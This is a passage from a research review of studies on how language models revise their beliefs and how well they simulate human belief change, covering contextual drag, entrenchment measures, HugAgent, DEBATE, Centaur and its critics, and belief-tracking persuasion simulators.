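Results are less favourable on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect draft solutions and told them to check the drafts before solving the problem afresh. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of competition problems, one wrong draft reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7%, and that of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8%. Accuracy usually fell even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. Other models had written many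 of the drafts, so these results mainly measure the effect of incorrect text in general. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote among its independent attempts improved.

A single unsupported sentence in a model's reasoning can change which action it prefers. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning about moves on a grid and inserted a claim, with no reason given, that on a second look its runner-up move was correct. The agent's preference switched to that move every time if its confidence had been below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even if it had been at least 95%. Such a sentence normally reports the result of a check, and the agent responded as though the check had taken place. *Pigeonholing* (2026) likewise finds that earlier mistakes in a conversation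 can lead models into errors on questions they would otherwise answer confidently.

A model can't discount its own words unless it can tell which words are its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models with further training do this implicitly. Their next-word predictions are much more concentrated when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, a difference that was essentially absent before the further training. In OLMo-3, an open model with checkpoints from each stage, the effect appeared after training on example answers, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. However, becoming more certain after reading its own words doesn't show that a model discounts them. The models often settled on a topic before writing, so their words may have been good evidence of what they were about to say. G. and Lindsey didn't test whether the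 models also became surer of facts.

*Martingale Score* (He, Qiu et al., 2025) tests for unjustified confidence by checking whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which its belief will move, which it should not do for a Bayesian. A second model rated the beliefs expressed before and after reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and paper reviews. Beliefs above average tended to rise further, and models that showed more of this entrenchment made less accurate forecasts. But the imitator in the opening example would pass this test, because it moves from 50% to 90% half the time and to 10% the other half, so its average belief never changes. Detecting its unjustified confidence requires comparing that confidence with the truth, or checking whether anything it read could justify the change.

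Rewarding correct answers may fix self-delusion, but it also changes what the model learns. Counterfactual teaching scores the model against what an expert would have said, including the expert's mistakes. Reinforcement learning on correct answers doesn't reward the model for imitating a juror who updates slowly, and can train it not to.

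## Tests of language models on human belief change

A real language model may mispredict a change of mind because transcripts aren't enough to determine how people update their beliefs, because it had too few transcripts to learn from, or because it was never trained to predict people.

### Guessing one person's answers

Li and colleagues built the HugAgent benchmark from the answers of 54 people, selected for answer quality from more than 120 participants. Each person filled in a questionnaire and answered 8 to 20 questions from an interviewing chatbot. From the interview, a model must infer the person's current beliefs and predict how their ratings would change if a policy changed. A predicted rating counts as correct if it is within two points of the person's own on a ten-point scale, or within one point on a five-point scale.

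The best model scored 78% on current beliefs, compared with 85% for people retested after two weeks. On updates, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. GPT-5.1 scored 67%. Always guessing the most common answer would score 66% on current beliefs and 58% on updates. The best models were about three-fifths of the way from that baseline to the human score on current beliefs, but only about two-fifths of the way on updates.

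The human figures come from just 13 people, with a margin of error of about five points. They measure how reliably people repeat their own answers, which is different from how well anyone else could predict those answers. The researchers kept the answers about policy changes out of the interviews, so a model had to infer how someone updates without seeing an example. Even an ideal forecaster might fall well short of 86%, so part of the gap may be a failure of identification.

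Longer interviews of the same kind did not help. Giving models the full interview instead of five answers raised accuracy on current beliefs by about five points, which could be due to chance, and changed accuracy on updates by no more than one point. In a smaller test with 23 people, the researchers kept the first seven answers and replaced the rest with small talk about the weather. The models predicted updates as well as before.

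Li and colleagues also varied whose answers GPT-4o received, and on which topic.

| What GPT-4o received | Current beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 58% | 40% |
| The person's answers on the same topic | 75% | 63% |
| The person's answers on another topic | 59% | 45% |
| (Random guessing) | 52% | 43% |

Someone's views on zoning, for example, did little to help the models predict how that person would update on healthcare. Given another person's answers on the same topic, the models predicted updates with 39% accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic and do not pick up a person's own way of reasoning. However, people may not reason the same way from topic to topic. In the experiments with urns and theft stories, people updated differently on the same statistical problem when the researchers presented it differently. To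 tell how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the models, researchers would need to know how well a person's actual updates on one topic predict their updates on another.

The models were better at predicting which way people would move than whether they would move. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time about whether a person's opinion had changed, compared with 80% for the retested people. It was right about the direction 89% of the time, compared with 97%. These general-purpose models had not been trained on such interviews, so training might help them better predict when people change their minds.

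### Right on average and wrong about individuals

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared simulated belief updates with real ones in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, and rated the statement again. Six language models then simulated each person, using the same comments, the person's first rating, and a profile of the person's demographics and personality.

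| Model | Average human rating minus model rating | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama had a directional bias that was statistically significant after a correction for testing six models. But positive and negative errors cancel in the first column, so GPT-5-Mini could have the smallest average difference despite having the second-largest errors. The comments also changed the overall distribution of human views only slightly, so a model could do well on the test for bias by predicting that people would stay near their first rating.

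The simulated people changed their ratings more often than the real ones, but usually by less. In HugAgent, by contrast, models too often predicted no change, but the tasks were different. HugAgent asked people to imagine a changed policy, which gives them a good reason to reconsider, while many people in the newer study read three comments from strangers and kept their opinion. The models in both studies had trouble predicting when a person would change their mind.

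It is unclear whether this error is about how people update their beliefs or how they report them. Someone whose support for basic income weakens slightly may choose "agree" both times, so some people with unchanged ratings probably did change their beliefs. A model could have the right updating rule and still be wrong about how much a belief must move before a person reports a change.

The models also ranked the three comments by how convincing the person would find them. Their rankings were unrelated to people's actual rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, while each model tended to favour the same comments whoever it was simulating.

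When the models had to guess the first rating from the profile, all six produced biased final ratings, probably in part because they lacked information. If age, job and personality have little to do with what someone thinks of penalty shootouts, training won't enable a model to infer that person's view from them. But the models also predicted too few strong opinions overall, and training on real survey answers could correct that.

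Simulations of online debates usually run for many rounds, each starting from the beliefs the models produced in the last. Pohl and colleagues expect errors to build up in such simulations, although their experiment covers only one round. They also tested 18 other models. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families generally had smaller errors, but directional bias showed no consistent relation to size.

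### Training on human discussions

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of data, can show how much of models' difficulty comes from never having learned the task. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 people in the US discussing 107 controversial topics in groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, then had a short online chat with each of the other three in turn, writing a public post before each chat. At the end, they privately rated the statement again. The record therefore includes everything each participant read during the session, along with their belief before and after it.

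Language models then played the participants. Each simulated person started with the real one's demographic details, first private rating and first post, and the models generated the rest of the discussion. Members of simulated groups came to agree with each other more readily than real people did. The table shows how the spread of opinion within groups, measured as a standard deviation, changed for real people and for Llama 3.1 8B.

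| | People | Llama before fine-tuning | Llama after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Private ratings | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.06 |

The differences in public posts are small compared with their standard errors of around 0.15, so the private ratings are more informative. Before fine-tuning, Llama's simulated people moved too far towards the opinions of their chat partners. In one discussion, a participant said throughout that they distrusted the mainstream news. The original model had this person say they had changed their mind and finish at the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned model kept their opinion the same.

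The researchers fine-tuned the model on 565 of the groups to predict what each participant wrote next. It improved on groups it had not seen and, in a separate test, on new topics. Two other small models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, showed the same pattern. A modest amount of ordinary imitation removed most of the excess agreement, so the excess was mainly due to a lack of training on such discussions.

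Gaps remained in how individuals changed their opinions, especially in private. Chuang and colleagues suggest that this is because the dialogue constrains private opinions only indirectly, as one would expect if the same words can come from different beliefs. The spread of opinions in a group also reveals little about its members' updating rules. If two members persuaded each other and swapped opinions, the spread would not change.

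Even after fine-tuning, the models made larger errors when they continued from their own generated messages than when they continued from the real ones. This could happen because the models treat their own words as evidence, but an accumulation of small mistakes could also explain it.

### Centaur and its critics

Marcel Binz and colleagues used far more data to build Centaur in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose, and trained the model to predict the choices.

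In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) praise the data set and acknowledge that Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised cognitive models in the comparison. But they call it a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory has to rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. They expect Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if the data contained it, so its success does not explain why people forget. This is a fair criticism of the method as a source of explanations, but the trained model does make definite predictions that researchers can test in new experiments.

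Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that many internal mechanisms could produce the same choices. They compared models on the two-step task, a standard test of whether people plan ahead or just repeat choices that were rewarded. Other language models, not fine-tuned on the task but able to look up a description of it, fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A good fit on this task is therefore weak evidence that Centaur's mechanism is right, though the comparison doesn't show that it is wrong.

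Some critics also suspected Centaur of exploiting patterns in past choices while ignoring the experiment. In two studies of four experiments each, much of its accuracy survived when the researchers removed the instructions or left only the person's earlier choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on the same data and tested them on 27 experiments. They kept the wording of each session but hid what the participant saw and the result of each choice. This removed about 76% of the improvement from fine-tuning and pushed the models' predictions below chance. The models evidently use the evidence in the experiment, though not necessarily as people do.

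Oh and Gobet trained 14 models in all, and their results bear on whether more data would be enough. The table shows the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person actually made, calculated from the model's average loss. The two columns cover different experiments, so the numbers are only comparable within a column.

| Model | New people, familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
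| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 48% | |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 59% | |
| Centaur (70 billion), as rebuilt by Oh and Gobet | 59% | |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, before fine-tuning | 52% | 42% |
| Range of eight fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models | 58–60% | 36–45% |

On familiar experiments, a model with less than 1% of Centaur's parameters did almost as well, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. Much of the remaining error may come from randomness in people's choices, which no model can predict. On new experiments, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Adding participants on the same tasks would therefore help little, and adding a wider range of tasks would probably help more. Even perfect predictions would not distinguish c from k in the urn task.

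### An unfamiliar test of belief

A newer experiment, reported in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), separates how people gather evidence from what they conclude from it. Players see four buttons that flash red or green when pressed. One flashes red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the unusual button. A Bayesian starts by giving each button a 25% chance of being the unusual one. If the first button pressed flashes red, its chance rises to 37.5%, and if it flashes green, its chance falls to 6%.

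Forty-six people played 100 games each and named the right button about 61% of the time. The best possible strategy averages 68%, and guessing gets 25%. The researchers split each player's shortfall into two parts by calculating how well a Bayesian would have done with the evidence the player had gathered.

| Percentage points lost to | People | Language models with extended reasoning (average of eight) |
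|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of buttons to press | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Poor conclusions from the evidence | 5.8 | 2.9 |

The strongest models scored about the same as people overall but made different mistakes. Centaur performed near chance and no better than comparable Llama models. According to Guiomar and colleagues, fine-tuning on human choices did not recover the human strategy.

Centaur's poor result on the button game is good evidence that its training didn't give it a general human updating rule, but weaker evidence that imitation can't produce one. Centaur had never trained on the game, and Oh and Gobet found that models of this kind transfer poorly to new experiments. It also answered without extended reasoning, and many ordinary models did badly without it too. Fine-tuning a model on the 4,600 human games and testing it on new players would be a fairer test of imitation.

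To compare people and models more closely, the researchers fitted a model of memory and choice:

chance of naming a button ∝ e^(κ × remembered evidence for that button)

The remembered evidence is a weighted sum of the amounts each flash should add to a Bayesian's log-probabilities. One parameter determines whether early or late flashes count for more, and κ determines how closely the final choice follows the total. The estimates for Centaur show forgetting, with early flashes counting for less, and a low κ, which means its choices followed the total only loosely.

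Choices can be used to infer the relative weight of early and late evidence, because it changes which button a player names, but not the overall weight of the evidence, because κ can offset it, just as k offsets c in the urn case. A low κ could therefore mean either that Centaur forms weak beliefs from the evidence or that its choices follow its beliefs loosely.

### Copying choices and copying habits

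Small errors in predicting single choices can add up to behaviour unlike a human's over a whole session. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) measured patterns of behaviour in three tasks. In one, players choose repeatedly from four decks of cards with different risks. The study recorded how often they stayed with a deck after winning, left it after losing, or repeated their last choice regardless of the result. Three of the four researchers work for a company that verifies whether users are human.

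They compared two ways of training models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Action imitation trained a model to predict each human choice. Process-level training added a penalty for having the wrong habits:

loss = loss on each choice + λ × Σ weight × [(model's habit − human average) / human standard deviation]²

The sum runs over the measured habits. For example, if a model assigns a 30% probability to choosing the same deck again, that 30% goes into its estimated repetition rate. The penalty pulls this rate towards the human average.

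On average across the habits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from people by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. Centaur differed by 0.44, action imitation by 0.40 and process-level training by 0.22. Training on choice data therefore made models much more like people. Rmus and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell people's sessions from models'. The next table shows how often it labelled a fine-tuned model's session as a person's.

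| Training | Same task, habits used in training | Same task, other habits | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action imitation | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Process-level | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Process-level training lost most of its advantage when the classifier was applied to other habits, and nearly all of that advantage on a different task. On that task, the average distance from people was about 0.6 standard deviations for both methods.

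All these habits can be calculated from the recorded choices, so a model that imitated the choices perfectly would show the same habits without any extra penalty in training. Process-level training helped because action imitation was imperfect. It adds no new evidence about belief and, despite its name, doesn't train a model to follow a person's thought process. In the slot-machine experiment, linking such habits to beliefs required eye-tracking data.

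The penalty also pushes the model toward the average player. Suppose half the players always stay after a win and the other half stay 60% of the time. A model that stays after 80% of wins in every session would incur no penalty for this habit, even though no player in the data stays at that rate.

### Building a belief into the model

Other researchers give the model an explicit belief and a rule for changing it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages, and at the end.

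The researchers sorted 84 of these belief histories into two groups. On average, people in one group finished 4 points closer to the persuader's side, and people in the other finished 44 points closer, typically after moving a long way early on and then partway back. The overall average of 23 points describes neither group well. However, a method set to find two groups will find them in any data, and Moore and colleagues say that these two differ mainly in how far people moved.

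Their simulated person has a small network of related beliefs for each statement. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention spans makes the person more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. A language model breaks the persuader's message into separate claims, a fixed rule adjusts the probabilities in the network, and a language model writes the reply. The researchers compared this design with an ordinary language model playing the person, and with one that received a description of the network but no rule for updating it.

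GPT-5.4 rated how human each conversation and its belief reports looked. Real people scored 80 out of 100, and the simulator with the updating rule scored 81. The other two simulators scored about 64 and 65, so describing the belief network to a language model was not enough to match the human score. But a language-model judge may score tidy belief histories higher than realistic ones.

The explicit rule also made the simulator less susceptible to repeated assertion. A crude persuader that only repeated that the statement was true, or false, moved the two simulators without the rule more than GPT-5's arguments did. In a case about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the ordinary model's belief from 2.7% to 3.0%, while bare assertion moved it to 92%. The crude persuader moved the simulator with the rule less than GPT-5 did. The crude persuader was not tested on people, so this comparison relies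 on the reasonable assumption that they would not find it very convincing.

Results were much closer when Moore and colleagues compared the simulators directly with people, using one statement and 76 participants. They started each simulator from a real person's beliefs, then compared its final beliefs with those of other people who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 with the explicit rule and 0.145 with each of the two alternatives. Using a real person as the predictor gave an error of 0.151. The researchers treat this as a pilot result. More data could show whether the small difference is real, but starting beliefs alone may not contain enough information to predict much better.

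This simulator's designers chose how strongly claims should move beliefs. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a model that learns beliefs from records of what people did during real disasters, without belief labels. In the model, each person holds several yes-or-no beliefs, such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured", and revises them as information arrives. These beliefs determine whether the person waits, looks for information, prepares or leaves.

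The beliefs can reinforce each other. The model gives every combination of beliefs a probability

probability of a combination ∝ e^(scores of the beliefs + scores of the pairs)

Suppose two beliefs each have a score of zero, and holding both adds a pair score of ln 3. The four combinations then have weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the person has a 50% probability of holding both beliefs and a 67% probability of holding each one. Without the pair score, these probabilities would be 25% and 50%.

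Training adjusts the scores until the beliefs predict people's actions. Since the model predicts actions only through the beliefs, it must use at least some of its hidden variables to predict them well. Chen and colleagues report that it predicted actions significantly better and recovered belief histories consistent with human reasoning. They also compared the beliefs with people's own reports, which they collected separately and did not use in training. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can learn something about beliefs from behaviour alone.

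It also took an outside assumption because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the actions don't determine the direction of a belief. A model in which people leave because they think their home is in danger fits the data exactly as well as one in which they leave because they think it is safe. The urn speaker whose c and k were both negative posed the same problem. Chen and colleagues settle the direction by tying each belief to a language model's representations of "yes" and "no" answers to the corresponding statement.

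That anchor draws on what the language model already learned from other text. It gives the belief a direction, but probably doesn't determine whether a person who fled thought the danger was 70% or 84% likely, because the part of the model that turns beliefs into actions can adjust to fit either number. Self-reports could also help determine the scale, if people report their probabilities accurately.
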